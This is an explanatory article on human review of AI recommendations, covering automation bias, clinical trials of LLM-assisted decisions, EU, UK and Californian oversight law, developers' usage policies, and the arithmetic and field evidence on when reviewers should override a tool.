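# Human review of AI recommendations: when a person should override the machine, and what keeps that person deciding

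## What a human review protocol is, and why adding a reviewer is not enough

A human review protocol is a set of written rules for checking the decisions a machine proposes, called its *recommendations*. The rules cover which cases a person looks at, in what order and with what information, and what happens when the person and the machine disagree. The subject has grown with the spread of large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that produce answers, summaries or recommendations in ordinary language. Organisations now use them on grant applications, scientific papers, legal files and patient records. The *reviewer* is the person with authority to accept, change or reject a recommendation, and an *override* is a reviewer's decision that differs from the recommendation. In a *human-in-the-loop* arrangement, a person must act before the machine's output takes effect.

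Every legal regime for automated decisions relies on human oversight as a safeguard, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). But in experiments that measured the person, the machine and the two together, the pair did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Whether a reviewer protects anyone depends on the rules she works under.

### One application, from file to decision

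Suppose a research funder receives 1,000 applications in a round. An LLM writes a half-page summary of each one and recommends "fund" or "reject". A reviewer then confirms or changes the recommendation. One application comes from a university team that wants to test a cheap arsenic sensor in village wells.

Before the reviewer sees this application, whoever wrote the prompt, the instructions sent to the model with the application, has decided what counts as merit and whether the model returns a verdict, a score or only a list of evidence. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, locates a good deal of authority at this stage, where merit becomes a score and opportunity becomes an eligibility threshold. So the protocol needs a rule on who approves the prompt and what form the output takes. If the output includes a confidence figure, somebody must also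 check its *calibration*, which is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. About 80% of the recommendations made with 80% confidence should turn out right.

The next step is *routing*, the choice of which cases, or which parts of a case, go to a person. The funder could send a reviewer the whole sensor application, only its budget, or nothing if the recommendation looks safe. If the reviewer gets the whole application, the protocol has to specify whether she reads it and notes her own view before opening the summary, or starts with the summary, which is quicker. It also has to specify how much time she has and what the screen shows her about the model's reliability. Often the screen shows only a *disclaimer*, a general notice that the model may be wrong, with no link to any particular answer.

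Now suppose the recommendation is "fund" and the reviewer doubts that the team has access to any wells. She needs to know what justifies an override, whether she must write down a reason, and whether a colleague has to agree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists another rule, which organisations easily forget, that reviewers must document their reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Without this rule, agreeing is always less work. Somebody also has to check the reviewer. The funder can audit a sample of her agreements, or place a *seeded error* (a known mistake) among her cases to test whether she catches it.

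### Approving, watching and auditing

The sensor application went through a process in which a person approves each decision. A book-length taxonomy of oversight describes this person as *in* the loop. It also describes people *on* the loop, who monitor and step in on exceptions, and people *over* the loop, who set objectives and review aggregate performance.

With a person on the loop, the funder's letters might go out automatically after two days unless the reviewer stops one. This saves her time, but doing nothing now approves a letter, so a bad rejection stands if nobody notices it. With a person over the loop, the funder would review the whole round afterward. It might find that the model rejects small colleges far more often than large universities, which is hard to see one file at a time, but the sensor team would already have its letter.

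Even under the strictest-sounding protocol, in which a person approves every decision, the amount of scrutiny can vary widely. Two funders could each have a person approve the decisions on 1,000 applications, and both could truthfully report a human in the loop. If the first funder's reviewer spends half an hour on each application, the work takes 500 hours. If the second's spends two minutes, it takes about 33 hours, but the reviewer has time to read only the half-page summary and little else.

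### Ways for a review to go wrong

*Hallucination* is plausible model output that is false or has no support in its source. *Applications and Concerns of ChatGPT and Other Conversational Large Language Models*, a systematic review of LLMs in health care, describes false claims supported by fabricated references and written persuasively enough to mislead. For example, the summary of the sensor application might include a claim that the team has already tested forty prototypes, with a citation to an article, when the application mentions neither. That claim would look the same as the true ones around it.

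Whether the error matters depends on the reviewer. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough scrutiny. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. The funder's reviewer shows the same bias if she stops opening the budget because "fund" is already on the screen. Ji notes, drawing on earlier work on algorithmic decision support, that having formal authority does not remove this bias.

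*Over-reliance* is the resulting mistake of following the machine when it is wrong, as she would if she confirmed "fund" because of forty imaginary prototypes. *Under-reliance* is rejecting the machine's answer when it is right. After being misled about the prototypes, she might dismiss a correct "reject" on the next file, whose applicants are ineligible. *Appropriate reliance* is following the machine when it is right and her own judgment when it is wrong, so that she confirms the correct rejection and overrides the unsupported recommendation to fund.

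The share of recommendations she accepts shows none of this. A reviewer who agrees 95% of the time may not be paying attention, or may have an excellent model. To find out, the funder needs cases with known answers and two measures: the *catch rate*, the share of wrong recommendations she overrides, and the *false-override rate*, the share of right recommendations she overrides. Measuring her effort is a poor substitute for either, because a person can do *verification*, which means checking an answer against another source, without finding the error. The reviewer might look up the article on the prototypes, see that it exists, and miss that it concerns a different sensor.

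### Why the pair can do worse than the machine

If the funder keeps a reviewer as a check on the model, it needs to know whether the two together decide better than the model would alone. Many studies use an easier test, which is whether people do better with the model than without it.

In a trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems that might arise at home. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had supplied the lists of relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to join a control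 group that could use whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did better than the LLM users at identifying conditions and about as well at choosing a course of action.

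In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out some of the information the model needed. "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model," Bean told NPR, in a report by Riddle (2026), *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*. A relevant condition came up in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, depending on the model, but users often left it out of their final answer. They were hardly better than chance at picking the good suggestions out of the bad. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, while the users' final lists were correct 38.7% of the time.

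Only part of this applies to a professional reviewer. The funder's model receives the whole application, so nobody has to know what to tell it. Sorting good suggestions from bad is still difficult, though a trained reviewer would probably do it better than a member of the public. A reviewer at a funder makes a decision, which is closer to choosing a course of action than to listing conditions. On that task the models' lead was the smaller of the two, at about a dozen points, and was not statistically significant for Llama 3. In Riddle's report, OpenAI objected that the trial used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since corrected some of the problems. That is a fair objection, and Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but they doubt that the gain would necessarily reach the user.

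An earlier trial found a similar gap among doctors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 US physicians in late 2023 to use either GPT-4 plus their usual resources or those resources alone. Each had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the candidate diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

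This result does not establish that experts waste good advice, although people often cite it as evidence that they do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the interval is consistent with a modest benefit. The trial also did not test why the physicians failed to match the model. The researchers had refined the prompt for the model-only runs over several attempts, but they gave the physicians a chatbot without training them to use it. They also did not give the physicians a finished recommendation to review, as a review protocol would.

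Two other trials did find a benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, physicians again had GPT-4 available, but they decided what to do for a patient rather than making a diagnosis. Those with GPT-4 scored about the same as the model alone. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* puts the benefit at 6.5 percentage points over conventional resources among 92 physicians, with those using GPT-4 taking about two minutes longer per case. The same review suggests that the contrast with the diagnostic trial could come from the task, the available information, the scoring or the interaction. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues changed the interaction. They had 70 clinicians and a purpose-built GPT system assess each case independently, and the system then set out where the two agreed and differed. Clinicians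 averaged 82% and 85% in two versions of this workflow, against 75% with traditional tools. The model alone scored 90%, but its difference from the workflows was not statistically significant.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most instructive trial for the funder, because its 97 clinicians, three quarters of them kidney specialists, responded to fixed suggestions instead of chatting with the model. Clinicians without AI had the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases, compared with 57.5% for those who saw GPT-5's suggestions and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. In 178 instances, a clinician started with a wrong answer and then saw a correct suggestion, but only 85 of those answers ended up right. Wrong suggestions turned only 1 of 69 right answers into a wrong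 one.

So under-reliance hurt these specialists' performance far more than over-reliance did. I would not generalize this to all professionals, because the control group had no other resources to consult, the written cases were tidy, and experts elsewhere have been easier to mislead. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists' accuracy fell when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Gains on written cases may also shrink in practice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial across 16 primary care facilities in Kenya, in which 9,691 patients saw clinical officers who worked with or without an LLM. The rate of treatment failure did not differ significantly (2.2% with it, 2.0% without).

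### The average across experiments, and what it leaves out

Most of the trials with LLMs are in medicine, but the same pattern appears in earlier research and in other fields. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). For tasks in which people chose among fixed options, as the funder's reviewer does, the shortfall was 0.27.

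The average combines two opposite results. When the AI was stronger, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54, but when people were stronger, the pair beat both by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust the machine. If that is right, a funder should find out how its reviewers compare with its model before it decides how freely they may override it. It should not rely on their professional status to decide this, since the type of participant made no significant difference in the pooled data.

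Most of those experiments used older predictive systems, and *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022–23. An update by the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI only and finds the loss again. People working with AI scored 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. These exact numbers call for some caution, because the second comes from only 54 experiments and AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, with small checks by the team. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the comparison across studies cannot show that the division of labour was the cause.

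These averages describe only the experiments that researchers chose to run, and Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the usual design handicaps the human. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that the typical study gave people a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 included such feedback. In those studies, people and AI together tended to perform better, most clearly when the AI also explained its answers, but none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so this is only a correlation.

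This finding is awkward for the funder because it gets little feedback on its rejections. If it funds the arsenic sensor, it may learn in a few years whether the sensor worked, but it will seldom learn what happened to the applications it turned down. A reviewer who wrongly confirms a "reject" may therefore keep doing so for her whole career without finding out.

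## What laws and AI developers require of a human reviewer

Rules that require human review mainly cover the reviewer's powers, her qualifications and the information she receives. They rarely set a standard for how many errors she must catch, so a funder could comply with most of them even if its reviewer wrongly confirmed rejections for years.

### The AI Act and the design of the system

The European Union's 2024 AI Act has the most detailed requirements. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses it. Its oversight rules apply only to "high-risk" systems, which according to the National Law Review include those for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Research grants are not on the Act's list, so the rules may well not apply to the invented funder, though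 they could if a fellowship amounts to a job. The rules are a useful checklist in either case.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must also deliver the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can do five things.

Reviewers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. If a funder's model often misreads budgets in foreign currencies, the reviewer needs to know this before she opens her first file. Reviewers must also be able to interpret the output correctly. A reviewer who sees "82" beside an application has to know whether it is a score out of 100, a rank, or the model's confidence in its recommendation.

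The third ability is to "remain aware" of automation bias. The article singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, as the funder's system does. But awareness is a state of mind, and the duty falls on a provider that may never meet the reviewer. The clause leaves unclear whether a warning in the manual would be enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the clause, criticises it for concentrating on providers when design and context also cause the bias, and calls the awareness requirement difficult to enforce. The funder controls much of the context. If it gives the reviewer two minutes per file, she may have no time to open the budget, even if she is fully aware of automation bias.

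The reviewer must also be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This power is broad, but the article does not give grounds for using it or address how difficult it may be to use. A protocol could let the reviewer confirm with one click but require a written case and a colleague's signature for an override, and she would still formally have the power.

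Finally, she must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it in a safe state. For the funder, a safe state would probably mean that no more letters are sent and the remaining applications go to people. If the reviewer noticed that the model had rejected every application from one country, reversing those rejections one at a time would take days, and the model would keep producing more.

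Article 14 requires the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. It sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum uses where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

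### The organisation's choice of reviewer

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Support presumably includes time, but the article does not mention hours or caseloads, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. The funder therefore largely decides whether the reviewer gets half an hour per application or two minutes.

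Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system and, if they have reason to think it presents a risk, to suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. These duties leave more evidence of what the system did than of what the reviewer did. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, says firms often present an organisational chart as proof of oversight, and does not consider this enough. A chart can show that a firm has a reviewer, but not that she read the sensor application.

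These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices.

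For systems already in use on those dates, the rules apply only if the design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A public agency that installed a high-risk hiring tool in November 2027 and never changed it significantly would have almost three years before the oversight duties applied. The Omnibus also weakened a separate duty on AI literacy, but it left the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, which might settle some of the questions those articles leave open.

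### When a score is already the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

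Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so adding a reviewer can take a decision outside it. This gives an organisation a reason to add a reviewer, but less reason to make sure the reviewer does much. Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines from 2018. They wrote that oversight has to be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

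The EU Court of Justice dealt with a related way around the article in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, which calculated people's probability of repaying. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court was concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted, applicants would lose protection, because they would have to ask the lender to explain a score it had not calculated and probably could not explain.

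The ruling matters most to the funder if the funder buys scores from an outside company. Suppose the company scores 1,000 applications for personal fellowships, and the funder rejects 590 of the 600 that score below 50. If being refused a fellowship affects a person significantly enough, the company's score could count as the decision, even though a person at the funder signed each rejection letter. The ten low-scoring applications that the funder didn't reject would not necessarily change this.

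A high agreement rate may therefore attract legal attention even if all 590 rejections were correct. A funder in this position would benefit from keeping other evidence of its reviewer's work, such as the opinion she recorded before seeing the score.

### How the United Kingdom and California define human involvement

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on *profiling*, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can also specify by regulation which arrangements qualify. The UK restricts solely automated decisions less than the EU does. Unless a significant decision uses sensitive data, such as health records,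 an organisation may generally automate it if it informs the person affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

California defines human involvement more exactly, in rules on automated decision-making technology that its privacy regulator finished in 2025. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If any of these requirements is not met, the business must follow the rules on notice, access and opting out. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply.

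A reviewer who has two minutes and reads only the half-page summary seems to fail the second part of California's test, whatever her title, if the application contains relevant information that the summary omits. In the UK, a lawyer could argue either way about whether her review is enough until ministers, regulators or courts say more. The Californian rules probably wouldn't apply to the funder, because they bind larger for-profit businesses and cover decisions on lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Its lawyers could still use the three-part test in their own protocol, since it is short and a manager can check most of it.

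### What the developers' terms add

An organisation that none of these laws covers may still have to provide human review because the company that supplies its model requires it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets the more demanding requirement. For recommendations in areas such as law, medicine, credit and insurance, "a qualified person must meaningfully review" the output, with authority to change it, before anyone relies on it as advice or uses it to implement a decision. A qualified person has the training or experience to evaluate output in that field, and a licence if the law requires one. The reviewer remains responsible for the accuracy of the result, and the person affected must be told that AI was used.

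ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, dates this policy to 12 November 2026 and lists housing and employment among the other areas. In an earlier update, Anthropic limited the requirements to consumer-facing output and excluded dealings between businesses. The new text is broader and applies to anyone who uses its products to make a high-risk recommendation.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". OpenAI replaced "decisions" in the previous version with "actions", which it now defines to include decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or "other consequential interests". A rejected grant could plausibly count. But OpenAI does not specify who must do the review. Its policy calls for a licensed professional to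 be involved in tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence, but grant review needs no licence, so a temporary assistant with no scientific training could apparently review the sensor application.

The December 2024 version of Google's prohibited-use policy for generative AI bars automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in high-risk domains without human supervision. "Supervision" is looser than "review", so it might cover someone who monitors the system and can intervene but doesn't review each decision. Google also doesn't specify what qualifications that person needs.

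A developer would probably struggle to check any of this. Anthropic and OpenAI both monitor use of their products and can cut off customers who break the rules. Monitoring may reveal that a customer is processing loan applications, but the human review usually happens later, on the customer's own systems. Neither Anthropic's review requirement nor OpenAI's policy describes a way to verify that a review took place, so for now customers are mostly responsible for checking their own compliance.

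### Green's objection to oversight mandates

Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms in government, thinks such requirements can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight expected of them, but that the policies still make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person in charge. Responsibility then moves from the officials who bought the tool to the employee who confirmed its output. If a newspaper found that the funder's model was rejecting small colleges unfairly, the funder could reply that a person had approved every letter, and the reviewer, who had two minutes per file, would be blamed.

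Green wants agencies to justify in advance why an algorithm is appropriate at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the plan before the agency uses the tool. Green does not conclude that agencies should remove the person and automate everything.

Green's claim about people's abilities may be too general. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024, people who were better than the AI at a task did even better when they worked with it, so some reviewers can oversee some tools. But an organisation can rely on this finding only if it has compared its reviewers with its model. None of the laws or policies above explicitly requires that comparison, although Green's demand for evidence would.

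Another response is to assume that individual overseers are unreliable and build institutions around them. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), borrows principles from democratic government, including public justification, limited terms of office and collective decisions. For the funder, this might mean rotating reviewers and having two of them decide difficult cases. That would make it harder to blame one tired employee, but two reviewers who start from the same summary can easily make the same mistake.

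Another argument for human review, apart from accuracy, is that a rejected applicant may want a person who will listen to her and answer for the decision. This is a good reason to have a reviewer, but it gives less support to the usual arrangement, because a reviewer who only confirms recommendations never hears from the applicant. Ji objects that work on oversight usually focuses on the operator, when it also matters whether the person affected can understand and question the decision. The GDPR and the UK Act partly address this through rights to contest decisions, but mainly for decisions that count as solely automated.

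Green's objection is strongest against a rule that an organisation can satisfy just by having a person present, and OpenAI's one-line prohibition is close to such a rule. The objection is weaker against California's test, which a reviewer who spends two minutes on a case could fail. But a reviewer could have the knowledge, information and authority that California requires and still miss most of the model's errors.

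### What the texts leave the protocol to settle

| Text | What it demands | What the protocol must still settle |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | A design that lets people understand, interpret, override and stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias | When an override is justified, and how to reduce the bias itself |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Time per case, caseload, and how to test competence |
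| GDPR, Article 22, with the SCHUFA ruling | No significant decision based solely on automated processing, outside the exceptions; a score can count as the decision | How to show that the reviewer did more than follow the score |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Meaningful human involvement, or else safeguards for the person affected | What makes involvement meaningful, until regulations or courts define it |
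| California's rules | A reviewer who can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and can change the decision | Which information is relevant, and whether she sees it before the output |
| Anthropic's policy | Meaningful review by a qualified person, and disclosure to the person affected | What counts as meaningful, and what record to keep |
| OpenAI's policy | Human review of high-stakes actions | Who reviews, and how thoroughly |
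| Google's policy (December 2024) | Human supervision of harmful automated decisions in high-risk domains | Whether a person approves each decision or only monitors them |

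## When the reviewer should override the recommendation

A reviewer with the legal power to override still has to decide when to use it. If she uses it too freely, the funder can end up with more wrong decisions than if she had confirmed every recommendation.

### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose the funder's model is right on 900 of 1,000 applications, where "right" means matching the decision an expert panel would reach after studying the full application. The reviewer has a catch rate of 40%, so she overrides 40 of the 100 wrong recommendations. Her false-override rate is only 5%, but that means she also overrides 45 of the 900 right ones. Her review therefore raises the funder's errors from 100 to 105.

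More generally, let *a* be the model's accuracy, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* her false-override rate. For each application, on average, she removes *c* × (1 − *a*) errors and adds *f* × *a*. Her overrides therefore help only if

*c* × (1 − *a*) > *f* × *a*.

If the model is right 90% of the time, her catch rate must be more than nine times her false-override rate. If she keeps overriding 5% of the right recommendations, she needs to catch more than 45% of the wrong ones. Equivalently, more than half of her overrides must be right. Of the 85 she made, 40 (47%) were right.

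The table applies the same reviewer, with the same two rates, to models of different accuracy.

| Model's accuracy | Errors without review | Errors she removes | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 80 | 40 | 160 |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| 96% | 40 | 16 | 48 | 72 |

This reviewer is useful when the model's accuracy is below about 89% and harmful when it is above that. So a funder that upgrades its model but keeps its old review habits could lose much of the improvement. A better model's errors may also be harder to spot, so she would catch a smaller share of them.

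The formula assumes that the reviewer has only two options, so overriding a wrong "fund" always produces a correct "reject". If she also set the size of each grant, she could replace one wrong figure with another, and her catch rate would overstate her contribution.

### How strong the evidence must be in a single case

The same condition applies to a single application. If the model is right 90% of the time, the odds that a recommendation is wrong are 1 to 9 before the reviewer looks at anything else. Whatever she then finds multiplies those odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of finding it if the recommendation is wrong, divided by the probability of finding it if the recommendation is right. The recommendation is more likely wrong than right only if this ratio is above nine.

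The reviewer doubts whether the arsenic-sensor team has access to any wells. Suppose she would have a similar doubt about 30% of the applications that the model wrongly recommends funding, and 10% of those it rightly recommends funding. The likelihood ratio is 3, which raises the odds of an error from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. If she overrode the model whenever she had evidence of this strength, she would be wrong three times out of four.

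But she could telephone the district water office. Suppose she learns that it has refused the team access, and that such refusals occur in 20% of cases where the recommendation is wrong and 0.5% of cases where it is right. This finding alone has a ratio of 40, which makes the probability of an error about 82%, so she should override. Her original doubt was a good reason to call, though not to override.

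Few reviewers will have such exact figures, but the test still rules out many weak reasons for overriding. For example, a reviewer who would have scored an application slightly lower probably feels that way about many good recommendations too. She should also be careful with evidence the model has already used. If the budget looks high and the budget was one of the model's inputs, the recommendation may already reflect that, and she would be counting the same evidence twice.

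The ratio of nine comes from the model's average accuracy. If the model gives a calibrated confidence for each application, the reviewer can use that instead. She needs a ratio of 1.5 to override a recommendation made with 60% confidence, but 49 for one made with 98%.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic case for an override in the 1950s. A formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor knows that he has just broken his leg. The doctor should override the formula, because a broken leg is far more than nine times as common among people who stay home as among people who go, which outweighs the formula's nine-to-one odds.

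The example works because the doctor knows a fact that the formula lacks, she can be sure of it, and it nearly settles the question by itself. The water office's refusal is similar, as is news that the lead scientist has left the university or that another funder is already paying for the same sensor.

Meehl generally favoured formulas over expert judgment, and the danger of his broken-leg example is that people see such exceptions too often. A reviewer may think she has special knowledge because she once met the applicant and found him disorganised. But she can't easily confirm that impression, and many disorganised people run successful projects. Field studies can test whether people can tell a broken leg from an impression like this.

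### Where overrides made decisions worse

The best field studies are of scoring tools that came before LLMs. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 cases in which 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city decided whether to release defendants before trial. A tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

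A judge might override because she wants to release more people than the tool would. To separate this preference from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many of the 80% that the tool rated lowest-risk would have missed court or been arrested again if released. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done, but the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, which let the researchers estimate it.

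On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the tool.

The better judges overrode at least as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups had about as much experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seemed to do better because of how they used information that the tool ignored. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case that involved someone else's arrest for a serious violent offence while on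 release. The funder would make a similar mistake if it rejected a sound engineering project because an unrelated one had just failed.

A funder might want to let only reviewers like the best 10% override freely, but it would have trouble identifying them. The judges averaged about 600 cases each, but Angelova and colleagues still considered most of the estimates for individual judges too imprecise to show who was good.

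Hiring managers did no better. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that used an online test for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. The test was useful, since people hired after its introduction stayed in their jobs about 25% longer.

The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone with a lower rating over someone with a higher one. Managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. Some of the applicants they passed over got a job later, which allowed a more direct comparison. Greens and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 14% and 12% longer than the red. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed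 only 4% longer, and that estimate was noisy.

Where the researchers could measure output per hour, they found no sign that managers were giving up some job tenure to get more productive workers. A more serious weakness is that the researchers could not see job offers. If every green applicant had turned down a job, the manager would still appear to have made an exception by hiring a yellow. The result held in applicant pools with at least as many greens as vacancies, where it is less likely that every green turned down a job.

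Hoffman and colleagues also warn that a manager's judgment may be worth more in skilled work. They cite Li and Agha, who found that human reviewers added information about the quality of scientific proposals that was missing from CVs and other quantitative measures. This finding is encouraging for the funder, but its reviewers' advantage may be smaller because its model reads the proposal as well as the CV.

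### Where people caught the tool's mistakes

The best evidence in favour of overrides comes from child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect need an investigation. A tool gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. After the county introduced it, staff discovered that a glitch had made some scores wrong, often because database queries returned zeros where they should have found records.

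This accident allowed De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, to compare the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. In a follow-up, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found a slight automation bias in the cases that needed approval, but workers still overrode most of the mistaken recommendations. They were particularly good at noticing when a score was too low. Their decisions also produced substantially smaller racial and socioeconomic disparities than the tool alone would have.

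These workers did so much better than the judges partly because they had heard the call and could open the records that the tool had miscounted. They also had an easier task. They had to resist a computing error, whereas the judges in the bail study had to predict behaviour better than a formula. De-Arteaga and colleagues make a related distinction between diagnosis, where a person could in principle find out the truth, and prediction, where everyone will sometimes be wrong. A reviewer who says that an application never mentions forty prototypes is more likely to be right than one who says that the sensor will fail.

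People can also help when a tool is designed around too narrow a goal. Fogliato and colleagues review research on stock control in which store managers improved on an automated ordering system by considering the cost of handling products in the store, which the system left out. The same review includes other studies of pricing and stock control in which overrides reduced performance.

College advising provides less direct evidence, because the advisers added to an algorithm's warnings rather than overriding them. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied five advisers at Georgia State University who worked with students in a randomised trial. The university's software flagged students at risk, and the advisers met them and decided what to do. One student could not walk long distances because of a medical condition, so an adviser planned a timetable with classrooms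 close together. The student went on to get good grades. The condition was a "broken leg", a relevant fact that the adviser knew but that was missing from the administrative data.

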